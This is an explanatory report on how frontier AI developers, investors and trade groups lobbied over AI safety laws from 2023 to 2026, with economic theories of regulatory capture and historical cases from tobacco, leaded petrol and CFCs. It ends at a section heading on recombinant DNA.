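# How frontier AI companies contest safety regulation, and which tactics have worked

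## The companies, the rules they contest and what counts as success

Frontier AI safety laws aim to prevent the most capable artificial intelligence models from causing catastrophic harm, such as mass deaths from a weapon that a model helped someone build, a crippling cyberattack, or a system that people can no longer control. They apply to frontier developers, the few companies that train such models. Lawmakers usually identify them by annual revenue and by a compute threshold, an amount of training computation (for example, 10^26 operations) above which the law covers a model. Since 2023, legislators in several US states, Congress and the European Union have drafted such laws. Some of the companies, their investors and their lobbying groups have fought particular bills, won changes to others and supported a few.

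### Who takes part

The main developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, which is now part of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. All of them gain from low compliance costs and from the freedom to decide when a model is ready for release, but their other interests differ. A duty to be able to shut a model down is much harder to meet for a company that publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, than for one that runs the model only on its own servers, because published copies cannot be recalled. A company that already tests for dangerous capabilities loses little when the law requires such tests. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts, none of them then working for a developer. A former congressional staffer told them that large companies may want their existing practices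 written into law so that competitors have to operate at the same level. Economists use the term "raising rivals' costs" for backing a rule because it burdens others more than oneself.

By late 2026 several heads of labs were asking for binding rules. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI leaders beg*, reported that on November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and government authority to block training or release, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on superintelligence. One company can pull in two directions, though. OpenAI was the most supportive of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, according to Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*. In the same month Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, described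 a super PAC, part-funded by OpenAI's president, that was trying to override state AI laws. (A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates.)

Investors such as the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which makes its money from start-ups, also have a stake in regulation. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, its founders, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024), called bad government policies the number-one threat to start-ups. Trade associations lobby for many member companies. A congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that these associations generally oppose any regulation of general-purpose AI, and European interviewees thought the largest members had the most influence over them. A developer can therefore praise a bill under its own name while an association it funds lobbies against it.

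Safety groups, mostly nonprofits, press for stricter rules and grade the companies' practices. They sometimes support the same bills as Anthropic but are not always its allies. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes a November 2026 statement that accused Anthropic of weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation. One signatory, Dan Hendrycks, said that other groups agreed in private but feared for their relationships or future funding.

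The officials who decide are also divided. State legislatures have passed most of the American law on frontier models. The National Governors Association wants federal rules for national risks and state power to protect consumers, workers and children (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘Humans must stay in control’*). Members of the Congress elected in November 2026 have shown support for strong AI rules, but Londono (2026) pointed out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that the president, who prefers light regulation, could veto any bill. President Trump's White House has worked against state AI laws since 2025, but its support for deregulation has limits. In June 2026 the government used export controls to cut off non-US citizens from two Anthropic models.

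### What a safety law can require

The lightest obligations require paperwork but leave nearly every choice to the developer, while the strictest give a government a veto over its products. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares six state bills, the EU's code of practice, an international pledge and a proposal by Anthropic. It finds a common core in all of them: assess the risks, reduce them, and publish a document explaining how.

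Of the rules companies contest, the duty to publish a safety framework constrains them least. The company writes the framework, may black out trade secrets, and must keep it current. Because the company largely decides what the framework contains, the duty works mainly by giving regulators, journalists and employees a public promise to hold it to.

Incident reporting constrains companies more, since they must disclose failures they might prefer to keep quiet. The rules differ largely in how soon companies must report. California's SB 1047, which never became law, would have required reports within 72 hours. Its successor, SB 53, allows 15 days, or 24 hours when someone faces an imminent threat of death or serious injury. The EU code has four deadlines, ranging from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

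In a third-party audit, an outside body, rather than the developer, judges whether the developer is following its framework or the law. According to CSIS, drafters in New York and California each included an audit requirement in their bills at some point but removed it amid industry opposition, while Illinois kept its requirement.

Liability, by contrast, leaves developers free to choose their precautions but makes them pay if harm follows, so its force depends on what victims can prove in court. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the draft SAFE AI Act in Congress would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

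The most restrictive rules are those that let the government block a release. The MONITOR bill, also before Congress, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which amounts to a license. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies, let the Commerce Secretary stop a release, and allow a federal agency to cap how fast capabilities grow. SB 1047 included a related requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely, but none of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan revived it.

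Narrowing a law's scope can limit all of these duties without changing their wording. The EU's heavier obligations start at 10^25 operations, while SB 53 starts at 10^26 and reserves its main duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. In May 2026, estimates by the research group Epoch AI placed three models above the higher threshold and about fifteen more between the two. Disputes over the threshold can therefore matter more than disputes over an entire clause. Later start dates also limit a law's effect, and most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months.

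### The main contests, 2023 to 2026

The entries below up to mid-2026 draw mainly on CSIS. The source for the September accord is the Associated Press report by Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, and the source for the pending federal bills is Hashim and colleagues.

| Date | Contest | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | President Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI safety | Took effect; President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
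| May 2024 | Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Leading AI companies signed a voluntary pledge |
| June 2024 | EU AI Act | Enacted, with extra duties for the strongest general-purpose AI models |
| September 2024 | California SB 1047 | Governor Newsom vetoed it |
| Mid-2025 | Ten-year federal moratorium on state AI laws | Congress dropped it |
| July 2025 | EU code of practice | Published, with outside evaluation required subject to exceptions |
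| September 2025 | California SB 53 | Became law |
| December 2025 | New York RAISE Act | Became law in a lighter form |
| December 2025 | Executive order against state AI laws | Took effect and set up a litigation task force |
| Mid-2026 | Illinois SB 315 | Approved, with mandatory audits |
| June 2026 | Federal access to models before release | Executive order made it voluntary |
| September 2026 | White House accord on internal controls and audits | Leaders of six companies signed a voluntary pledge |
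| December 2026 | FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills | Pending in Congress |

### Arguments, coalitions and methods

Researchers have classified these tactics in several ways. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 patterns of corporate influence and found 249 instances in 100 news articles about the EU AI Act negotiations and three AI summits. Claims such as "regulation stifles innovation" were among the most common. Because the sample is press coverage of four events, the count reflects what journalists noticed and is weak evidence of which tactics changed a rule. The experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues most often named agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions policymakers discuss (15 of 17 interviews), followed by direct advocacy (13). A simpler division into arguments, coalitions and methods is enough for tracing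 effects on particular laws.

One of five recurring arguments is that the risk is exaggerated. It often comes with the fear-mongering charge, the claim that those who warn of a danger overstate it for gain. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2025 paper, describes demands for more evidence as part of a "Deny and Delay Playbook" familiar from the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. The comparison is a reason to look at who is asking, but similar wording proves little by itself, since people also ask for evidence when there is little of it.

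Another argument is that safety rules harm competition. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning strict rules that only large firms can afford to follow. Wei and colleagues use the phrase more broadly, for any outcome of industry influence that goes against the public interest, and most of their interviewees worried that rules would be too weak or wouldn't exist at all. One interviewee, an economist, doubted that regulation could add much of a barrier to entry where a single training run costs a billion dollars. But as VandeHei and Allen quoted him, Sacks was talking about small custom models, so much of the disagreement depends on whether a given law's thresholds exempt them.

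Opponents also argue that compliance slows innovation, that differing state laws are too expensive to follow and one national rule is needed, and that restraint would let China take the lead. One interviewee in the 2024 study said that companies regularly make the argument about China to policymakers.

Large companies that oppose a bill have a reason to ally with small ones, because complaints about compliance costs draw more sympathy when they come from a start-up than from a trillion-dollar company. An industry association can also make one faction's view look like the consensus of the whole sector. An expert at a technical research organization told Wei and colleagues that perceived industry consensus was "by far the biggest channel of influence", because governments tend to defer to it.

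The methods are what participants do with the arguments:

- Amendment changes a bill from within, by deleting a duty or raising a threshold.
- Delay postpones a vote or a starting date. A moratorium is delay written into law, a fixed period in which states, or an agency, may not regulate.
- A weaker substitute gives legislators something to pass in place of the stricter bill.
- Preemption replaces state law with federal law. As a ceiling it bars stricter state rules; as a floor it displaces only weaker ones.
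- Election spending helps to choose the people who will vote on the next bill.
- Voluntary pledges offer conduct without legal force.

Pledges are the hardest of these to classify. The September 2026 accord says "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time, so the same promise could prevent a law or become the basis for one. Ordinary lobbying continues alongside all of the other methods. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that AI companies' spending on it jumped in the third quarter of 2026.

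### A test of success

A tactic succeeds when it moves a rule in the direction its user wanted, whether or not the change benefits the public. For example, a developer that persuades a legislature to drop an unworkable deadline has succeeded, but this is not regulatory capture under the definition Wei and colleagues use.

Establishing success is a problem of cause and effect, and political scientists have worked on it for decades. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, described three approaches. A researcher can trace the steps from lobbying to decision, ask participants who was influential, or compare the outcome with what each group wanted. Tracing tends to miss influence, because much of it happens in private. Comparison tends to overstate it, because other forces may push the same way. Dür recommended combining methods, and the following test does so:

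1. **Request.** Find what the company, investor or association asked for, preferably in a dated document from before the decision.
2. **Match.** Compare the final rule with that request.
3. **Cause.** Ask whether the change would have come anyway, and whether the decision-maker gave the requester's argument as a reason.
4. **Duration.** Check whether the change lasted.

In an invented example, a state senator introduces a bill that would require every frontier developer to pay for an outside audit each year and publish the result. On a scale of strictness, this draft scores 10 and having no audit requirement scores 0. In March a trade association writes to ask for the requirement to be deleted, so its preferred score is 0. The law that the governor signs in September only requires developers to disclose whether they had an audit, which scores 3. The distance between the rule and the association's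 preference has fallen from 10 to 3, an apparent gain of 7 for the association.

Suppose that in February, before the letter, the governor's staff had warned that the state had too few qualified auditors, and that the governor would have refused anything stricter than 4. The association's own contribution is then 4 − 3 = 1. If there was no such warning, and the senator explained the amendment with the association's argument, a figure nearer 7 becomes believable. Without the bill there would have been no duty, and compared with that the association lost 3. *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially*, a 2014 study of EU lobbying, found that assessments of success differ depending on whether researchers take account of this "reversion point", the rule that applies if nobody decides anything. Suppose also that the legislature restores annual audits two years later, after an accident. The association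 gained two years, which could still be worth a great deal to a member with a model ready to release.

The example also shows why a match alone proves so little. The governor may have agreed with the association from the start, voters may have wanted the same thing, or another group may have done the persuading. Legislators may also soften a bill because they expect a fight, in which case a company has influenced the text without sending a letter. Conversely, as Dür noted, a group that seems to have lost may have prevented something worse by countering its opponents.

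Success is also hard to judge in frontier AI because the rules and the companies' practices developed together. Anthropic published a safety framework in 2023, before any state required one, and later proposed a model transparency law while legislators were debating their own. CSIS attributes the similarity among the resulting rules to "coevolution", in which many of the same companies, academics and civil society groups advised on all of them. A close match between a company's proposal and a statute may therefore reflect influence from well before the bill, or shared advisers.

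The reasons people give for a decision can help show whether lobbying influenced it, but they are not fully reliable, because lobbyists like to claim credit and officials like to appear independent. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, opponents got the outcome they wanted, but in his veto message he faulted the bill for covering only the largest and most expensive models, which, taken at face value, is an argument for a broader law.

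A win that looked complete can count for less if it doesn't last. The California and New York bills lost their mandatory audits in 2025. But by December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX had agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The companies could still abandon this voluntary commitment, but the bills now before Congress would make outside checks compulsory.

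## What theories of regulation predict

The accusation that AI safety rules protect large companies from smaller ones comes from older economic theories about who gains from regulation. These theories also imply that a company seeking protection would support some kinds of rules and oppose others, so the accusation can be checked.

### Who gains from a rule

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. An industry may want subsidies, barriers to new entrants, restrictions on substitute products or help in fixing prices, and it offers politicians votes and campaign resources in return. It usually prevails over the public because each firm has a lot to gain, while each citizen loses too little to follow the issue. One of Stigler's tests used the weight limits that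 US states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railroads wanted them low. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, and also where railroads mostly hauled freight over long distances, so that trucks threatened them less. This evidence applies only partly to AI, because the weight limits restricted competition directly, whereas a safety test does so only as a side effect, if at all.

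Industries that want protection from competition rarely say so. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle, an economist who worked at the Federal Trade Commission, explained how they can get it anyway, using the example of laws that close liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support such laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers profit because their legal competitors have to close for a day. A politician can please both groups while citing only the Baptists' reasons. Marc Andreessen applied the idea to AI in a 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, comparing sincere believers in AI risk to the Baptists and chief executives who ask for regulation to the bootleggers. The same person can have both motives. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, argued that the leading labs' calls to slow down may be sincere but would also be strategically useful, because the labs would gain time to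 deal with the effects of their own models' progress. Evidence that a lab would profit from a rule is therefore little help in determining why the lab asked for it.

Steven Salop and David Scheffman worked out how such a profit could arise in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). A company's profit is its output multiplied by the gap between the price and its average cost:

profit = q × (P − AC)

A rule that raises a company's own costs can still increase its profits if the price it can charge rises by more than its average cost. Suppose a rule adds $1 per unit to the leader's costs and $3 to its rivals', and the market price rises by $2. The leader earns $1 more per unit, and its rivals earn $1 less. Unlike a price war, this strategy doesn't require the leader to take early losses or drive its rivals out of business. But if the law exempts the rivals, the price hardly moves and the leader earns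 about $1 less per unit.

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), thought that scholars alleged capture too readily. They held that anyone alleging it must give a defensible view of the public interest, show that policy shifted from that interest toward the industry's, and show that the industry intended the shift and worked to bring it about. They also distinguished strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, where the rules still do more good than harm. Carpenter added corrosive capture, in which companies weaken the rules that bind them. In Stigler's theory, by contrast, firms use regulation to keep competitors out, so evidence for one of these two kinds of capture can be evidence against the other.

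### When a fixed cost favours large firms

A rule favours large firms when its cost does not grow with the size of the firm. For example, a compliance cost of $2 million a year would be 40% of revenue for a company with $5 million in annual revenue and 0.4% for one with $500 million. It would be about 0.003% for Anthropic, whose revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August (Kahn 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). If the law exempts the small company, however, that company has no compliance cost and the rule slightly favours it.

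A revenue exemption also limits the burden on the companies still covered. If a law covers only firms with revenue above T, none of them pays more than F/T of its revenue, or 0.4% in this example when T is $500 million. A compute threshold sets no such limit, because a start-up can train a large model before it has sold anything. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour. Reaching 10^25 operations takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. Reaching 10^27 would cost about $1.4 billion.

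Some costs recur with every model. A company that sells 40 custom models and earns $20 million a year would spend a fifth of its revenue on assessments if each model needed one costing $100,000. A lab with one model family would pay for only one assessment.

At the frontier, the economist whom Wei and colleagues interviewed was probably right that regulation adds little to the cost of entry. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) estimated that producing frontier systems costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and that five to ten American firms do it. Adding $2 million to a $200 million project raises its cost by 1%. If safety rules harm competition, they are more likely to do so among the smaller companies below the frontier.

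### Sacks's charge against Amodei's plan

David Sacks has focused on those smaller companies. In August 2026 he called a proposed AI regulator "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that license drivers, and predicted long queues of models waiting for approval. On November 30, after *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed federal law, VandeHei and Allen reported that Sacks had called the burdens "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially labs with a single model family, and had contrasted them with the makers of small custom models.

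Much of the cost of an audit or a risk assessment does not depend on revenue, so paying it for each model would hurt a company with many small models, unless the law exempted the company. David Sacks objected to a threshold of 10^25 operations, which he put at about a hundredth of the computation behind leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He had attacked the same figure in October, when a bill Anthropic had drafted was circulating in Congress. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he said that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", but that the draft would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

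Amodei replies that Anthropic tries to limit its proposals in this way. In an August post archived by The Code, he wrote that they are meant to slow frontier companies while "advantaging" smaller competitors. He pointed out that SB 53 and SB 1047 both exempted companies below a certain revenue or training cost, and said that Anthropic had objected to SB 1047's threshold as too low. Anthropic's June 2026 framework does use 10^25 operations, but according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, a developer must also have more than $500 million in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research to be covered. A start-up with $5 million in revenue would be exempt, however much computation it used, unless its research spending passed the $1 billion mark. Sacks's objection therefore has very little force against the June framework, though it does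 have force against a law that relies on 10^25 operations alone.

Ball (2025) makes a better case about the future. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* argues that any fixed threshold for models will come to cover smaller firms as the frontier advances. Ball preferred to regulate the company as a whole, which would also avoid a separate bill for every custom model. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) has come to a similar view about thresholds. Its *What Counts as an AI Startup* argues that compute and training-cost thresholds fail to separate start-ups from larger developers and that revenue may work better. A revenue threshold would miss a lab with billions in funding and nothing yet to sell, but Anthropic's alternative test of research spending would cover it. The two sides are closer on this point than their language suggests.

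Another reply to Sacks is that small models can be dangerous too. VandeHei and Allen noted that safety advocates have long worried about models that people can download and customize, which may be left with few guardrails. Ball observed that anyone who has a model's weights can often remove its safeguards with very little computation. This argument is hard to reconcile with the one about exemptions, because a law that exempts small developers leaves their models unchecked. Placing the duty on the developer of the original large model would avoid burdening every business that adapts it, but that developer cannot control what people do with the model once it is public.

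Kahn accepted that large firms can comply with regulation more cheaply, but did not consider this a decisive argument against it. Restaurant chains probably find food safety rules easier to follow than small restaurants do, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants and the public is better off with the rules. Even a rule that big companies had skewed in their own favour might be only what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture. The restaurant comparison is less reassuring for an industry with five to ten leading firms than for one with thousands.

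Sacks's claim is premature by Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof, because no legislature has enacted Amodei's plan and no policy has yet shifted. Safety advocates accused Anthropic of something closer to corrosive capture. They said its draft bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and the company promised to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Both complaints about the draft could be correct, because a bill can impose paperwork on too many small companies and also restrain regulators when they face a large one.

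### Licences, audits, disclosure and liability

Licensing comes closest to what Stigler described, because nobody can enter the market without permission. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, judged that two of Amodei's principles together come close to a license to train, since an agency could stop a training run if it thought the model's safeguards were too weak for its capabilities. Waiting for approval hurts a start-up with one product more than a company with other income. But if only the most capable models have to wait, the delay hurts the leading companies more, because rivals can use the time to catch up.

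Much of an audit's cost is fixed, so the burden on small firms depends mainly on whether they need one and whether they need one for each model. Large labs may also gain if auditors take those labs' existing practices as the standard. Disclosure costs much less and can help smaller rivals learn how the leaders test their models. Penalties can also weigh more heavily on large firms. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes fines that are tied to global annual revenue and rise with repeated violations.

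The expected cost of liability is roughly the chance of causing harm multiplied by the damages. Unlike a fixed fee, it tends to grow with the number of users, so large and small companies may pay similar shares of their revenue. But bankruptcy limits how much a company with few assets can lose, so large companies bear more of the burden. If two companies each have a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of causing $1 billion in harm, one that could pay in full faces an expected cost of $1 million a year. One with $5 million in assets cannot lose more than that, so its expected cost is $5,000 a year. Compulsory insurance for the full amount would remove most of this difference.

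A company that wanted a lasting barrier against competitors would therefore have little reason to ask for liability. Obsolete's *The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations* made this point during the 2024 fight over SB 1047, saying that licensing might favour established players but "no firm wants to be exposed to more liability". Anthropic's position on that bill only partly fits. It proposed that a developer share liability if a poor safety plan contributed to a catastrophe, but in exchange it asked legislators to remove a heavier burden by giving up most enforcement before any harm occurred.

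We should also look for the opposite trade, in which a company accepts regulation in return for protection from lawsuits. Ball proposed a version in which developers who volunteer for certification by private bodies are shielded from liability when customers misuse their models. Large developers have the most to lose in court, so they should value such a shield most. Amodei has rejected the general idea. In a passage quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he wrote that compliance with AI laws should not protect companies from liability, and that regulation should come on top of existing product liability rules. This is only modest evidence against the moat theory, because he was defending existing fault-based law and not asking for anything stricter. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks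 prefers product liability to an approval regime. That preference is consistent with his concern for small firms.

### Whether technology companies seek barriers

Some cases support the theory, including Philip Morris in tobacco and Mattel in toys, but technology companies have rarely lobbied for regulatory barriers and have usually wanted fewer rules. Obsolete described the AI industry's opposition to SB 1047 as "fierce and nearly uniform", and suggested that companies hoped to keep writing their own rules because it was more profitable. If strict regulation reliably protected established companies from competition, at least the richest developers should have welcomed the bill.

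SB 1047 is an imperfect test. It exempted small developers and relied on liability, so even a company that wanted regulation to keep out competitors would have opposed it. There are also exceptions to the general pattern. In 2021 Mark Zuckerberg suggested to Congress that online platforms should keep their legal immunity only if they had adequate systems for removing unlawful content, and Facebook already had such systems. In 2023 Sam Altman proposed a licensing agency for powerful models in Senate testimony. Both were public statements, which cost far less than a sustained lobbying campaign, so the companies' requests once a bill existed are better evidence.

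### Predictions to check

The different accounts lead to different expectations about bills, letters and lobbying records:

- Companies that want a moat should ask for licences, low thresholds and separate duties for each model, and should resist exemptions for small firms. If Amodei's account is right, Anthropic's letters should ask for higher thresholds.
- A company trying to raise its rivals' costs should support duties that it already meets. Sincere supporters may do the same, so support for a rule that would force the company to change its own conduct is more informative.
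- Large developers should fight new liability, and when they do accept regulation they should try to get a legal shield in return.
- If the burden on start-ups is the real objection, investors' opposition should fade once a bill exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue. If it continues, they have other reasons, such as concern for start-ups that expect to outgrow the exemption.
- Corrosive capture should leave final laws with fewer or weaker duties than the drafts, and the deletions should match what companies requested. Capture that shuts out rivals should leave duties in place and extend them to smaller firms.

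## Industries that called risk claims exaggerated

Companies accused of endangering the public have often replied that their critics exaggerate. The makers of cigarettes, leaded petrol and CFCs (chlorofluorocarbons, gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans) all said this, and the dangers turned out to be real. In the 1970s, opponents of strict rules for genetic engineering and of a ban on the sweetener saccharin made the same claim, and later evidence mostly supported them.

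### Tobacco

In 1939 the surgeons Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey published evidence linking smoking to lung cancer, and an article in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* confirmed the link in 1950, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. After experiments on mice drew wide publicity, the heads of the largest US cigarette makers met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and hired a public relations firm, Hill & Knowlton. The firm wanted an understanding that no company would advertise its brand as less risky than the others, according to the US Department of Justice's *Proof Brief for the United States of America* (2007). Government lawyers wrote the brief to defend a court victory over the companies, so they had reason to pick the most damaging passages, but they took them from the trial judge's findings.

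On January 4, 1954, tobacco companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers, aiming to reach an estimated 43 million readers, according to court papers quoted in *TIRC Announced*. The text, reproduced in Frontline's *A Frank Statement*, is fairly mild. The companies said that no serious medical research should be "lightly dismissed", that "there is no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes" of lung cancer, and that critics had blamed tobacco for practically every disease over 300 years and then dropped the charges for lack of evidence. They promised to fund research through a new committee with independent scientific advisers.

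Some executives may have believed this in 1954, but their own scientists soon gave them reasons not to. In 1956 researchers at R.J. Reynolds reported that cigarette smoke contained several compounds that could cause cancer, and said the company needed to remove them. In 1958 Philip Morris's research director wrote that evidence "is building up that heavy cigarette smoking contributes to lung cancer". By 1962 a Reynolds report called the evidence against smoking "overwhelming" and the evidence on the other side "scant".

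In public, the tobacco companies continued to call the health risk of smoking an open question. Between 1958 and 1999 they paid more than $600 million to their trade association, the Tobacco Institute. The institute blamed "hysteria about smoking" in 1971 and described society as on the "brink of paranoia" in 1978. The research committee did little to settle the question. Its scientific chairman testified in 1960 that it had conducted no studies of tobacco smoke, and in a 1989 survey only one in six of the scientists it funded said their work had anything to do with smoking and health.

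The best-known description of the strategy comes from an advertising proposal at Brown & Williamson, another cigarette maker. Its author wrote that "Doubt is our product since it is the best means of competing" with the facts already in the public's mind. SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* and Medical Xpress' *Tobacco companies obstructed science, history professor says* (2007) date it to 1969, while the Justice Department's brief gives 1967. The longer extract on SourceWatch adds that a controversy would give the industry a chance to "put across the real facts", so the author may not have thought of the plan as lying, even though it was a plan to create a controversy for its own sake.

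Medical evidence was enough to bring warning labels and limits on advertising, but the tobacco companies' legal position collapsed only after outsiders could read their files. Frontline's *Addison Yeaman Memo* recounts how Merrell Williams, who worked for a law firm representing Brown & Williamson, took internal documents that later reached Congress and a professor in California. *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995) introduced a series of papers on the documents in JAMA. By then, states were suing to recover what they had spent on treating smokers. In 1997 Liggett, the smallest of the main manufacturers, broke with the others, admitted that smoking causes cancer and agreed to hand over documents.

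In 1998 the four largest tobacco companies settled with 46 states, agreeing to pay more than $200 billion over 25 years, restrict their marketing, dissolve three trade groups and publish documents, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *Master Settlement Agreement*. In 2006 federal judge Gladys Kessler ruled after a nine-month trial that the major manufacturers had run a racketeering conspiracy to deceive the public. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* reported that the penalties were small because an appeals court had already barred the government from claiming $280 billion in past profits. Kessler ordered the companies to publish corrections, but these did not run until 2017 and 2018, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*.

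The settlement came 44 years after the Frank Statement. Doubt about the science explains only part of the delay, because the companies also fought over who had authority to regulate them. But most scientists accepted that smoking causes cancer long before the companies lost much money over it.

### Leaded petrol

In October 1924 five workers died after exposure at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey that made tetraethyl lead, a petrol additive that stops engines from knocking. Everyone agreed that the concentrated liquid was deadly, but they disagreed about exhaust fumes, which Yandell Henderson, a gas warfare expert at Yale, feared would slowly poison the public. The Surgeon General called a conference for May 20, 1925, to decide "whether or not there is a public health question" in making and using leaded petrol (US Public Health Service, *Proceedings of a Conference*, 1925).

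Frank Howard of the Ethyl Corporation called the lead additive his company sold for gasoline a "gift of God". A. L. Berres, a trade union official, replied that his members cared more about protecting people's health than about preventing engine knock. Robert Kehoe, a young doctor advising the industry, made the argument that lasted. He held that nobody should give up such a useful product because of opinions, and that its critics had to show actual harm first.

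In *A Study of the Hazards Associated with the Sale and Distribution* of Ethyl petrol, Kehoe and Edgar (1925) proposed looking for harm in people who had worked with the product for a long time, since they faced more danger than anyone in the streets or at an ordinary filling station. If the most exposed group is healthy, everyone else should be safe. This reasoning works for acute poisoning, but leaded petrol had been on sale for only about two years, and a study of adult workers cannot detect slow damage to children. Kehoe made harm even harder to detect by comparing exposed workers with men in the same plant who did not handle the compound directly but could have absorbed lead too.

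The Surgeon General appointed a committee of seven experts and asked them to report by January 1 if possible. In *Report of Committee of Seven Recognized Authorities Appointed by the Surgeon General*, Howell, Chesley and colleagues (1926) found no good grounds for banning leaded gasoline if it was properly regulated, but they wanted further study in case longer use revealed chronic disease. Kehoe did much of that study while he was Ethyl's medical director and head of a university laboratory supported by Ethyl, DuPont and others. Rosner and Markowitz (1985), in *'Gift of God'*, concluded that the dangers were well known in the 1920s and that officials and scientists were pressured to minimise them.

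Two developments in the 1970s ended leaded petrol in the United States. Carmakers adopted catalytic converters to meet limits on other pollutants, and lead ruins converters, so new cars needed unleaded fuel. National surveys then showed that the lead in Americans' blood fell along with the lead in petrol. The Environmental Protection Agency first limited lead in petrol in 1973, cut the limit sharply in 1985 and banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996, 71 years after the conference.

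### CFCs

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine that destroys ozone. The ozone layer blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. DuPont, the largest producer, promised in a newspaper advertisement on June 30, 1975, to stop production if "reputable evidence" showed that CFCs harmed health by depleting ozone. About two weeks later a trade magazine quoted DuPont's chairman calling the theory "a science fiction tale" and "utter nonsense". Greenpeace sets the two statements side by side in *Du Pont* and accuses the company of a strategy of denial and delay.

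DuPont defended itself more carefully in a 1986 position statement. It had reasoned that "further regulatory decisions should await the findings of the scientific research" because the theory predicted gradual ozone loss, the company expected scientific answers fairly soon, and world production was not growing. For a while the science seemed to support this, and a fair-minded reader might well have expected DuPont to be proved right. A scientific assessment on the website of UNEP, the UN Environment Programme, apparently from 1981, reported that new findings about the chemistry had lowered the predicted long-run ozone loss from about 10% to about 6% in a year.

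The argument for waiting depended on the harm being gradual. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, which none of the models had predicted. Montague's *DuPont Now Favors Controls on Chemicals Harming Earth's Ozone* reports that DuPont supported worldwide production limits the following year, and that a spokesman attributed this to new findings, including a 40% seasonal drop in ozone over the South Pole.

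DuPont also had commercial reasons to accept limits on CFCs, even though scientists had not yet proved that the chemicals caused the ozone hole. The company faced the prospect of rules that applied only in the United States, while a treaty would bind its foreign competitors as well. DuPont was better placed than most of them to develop and sell substitutes, so it could accept limits without giving up the business.

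Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, 13 years after the hypothesis that CFCs deplete the ozone layer. It required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs. Later amendments ended nearly all production, and the ozone hole has since stopped growing. In 1988, after a NASA-led panel had strengthened the case against CFCs, DuPont decided to stop making the most damaging ones by the end of the century. In *Du Pont's position on CFCs*, Glas presented the decision as a response to advances in the science and urged other countries to ratify the treaty faster.

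### Recombinant DNA

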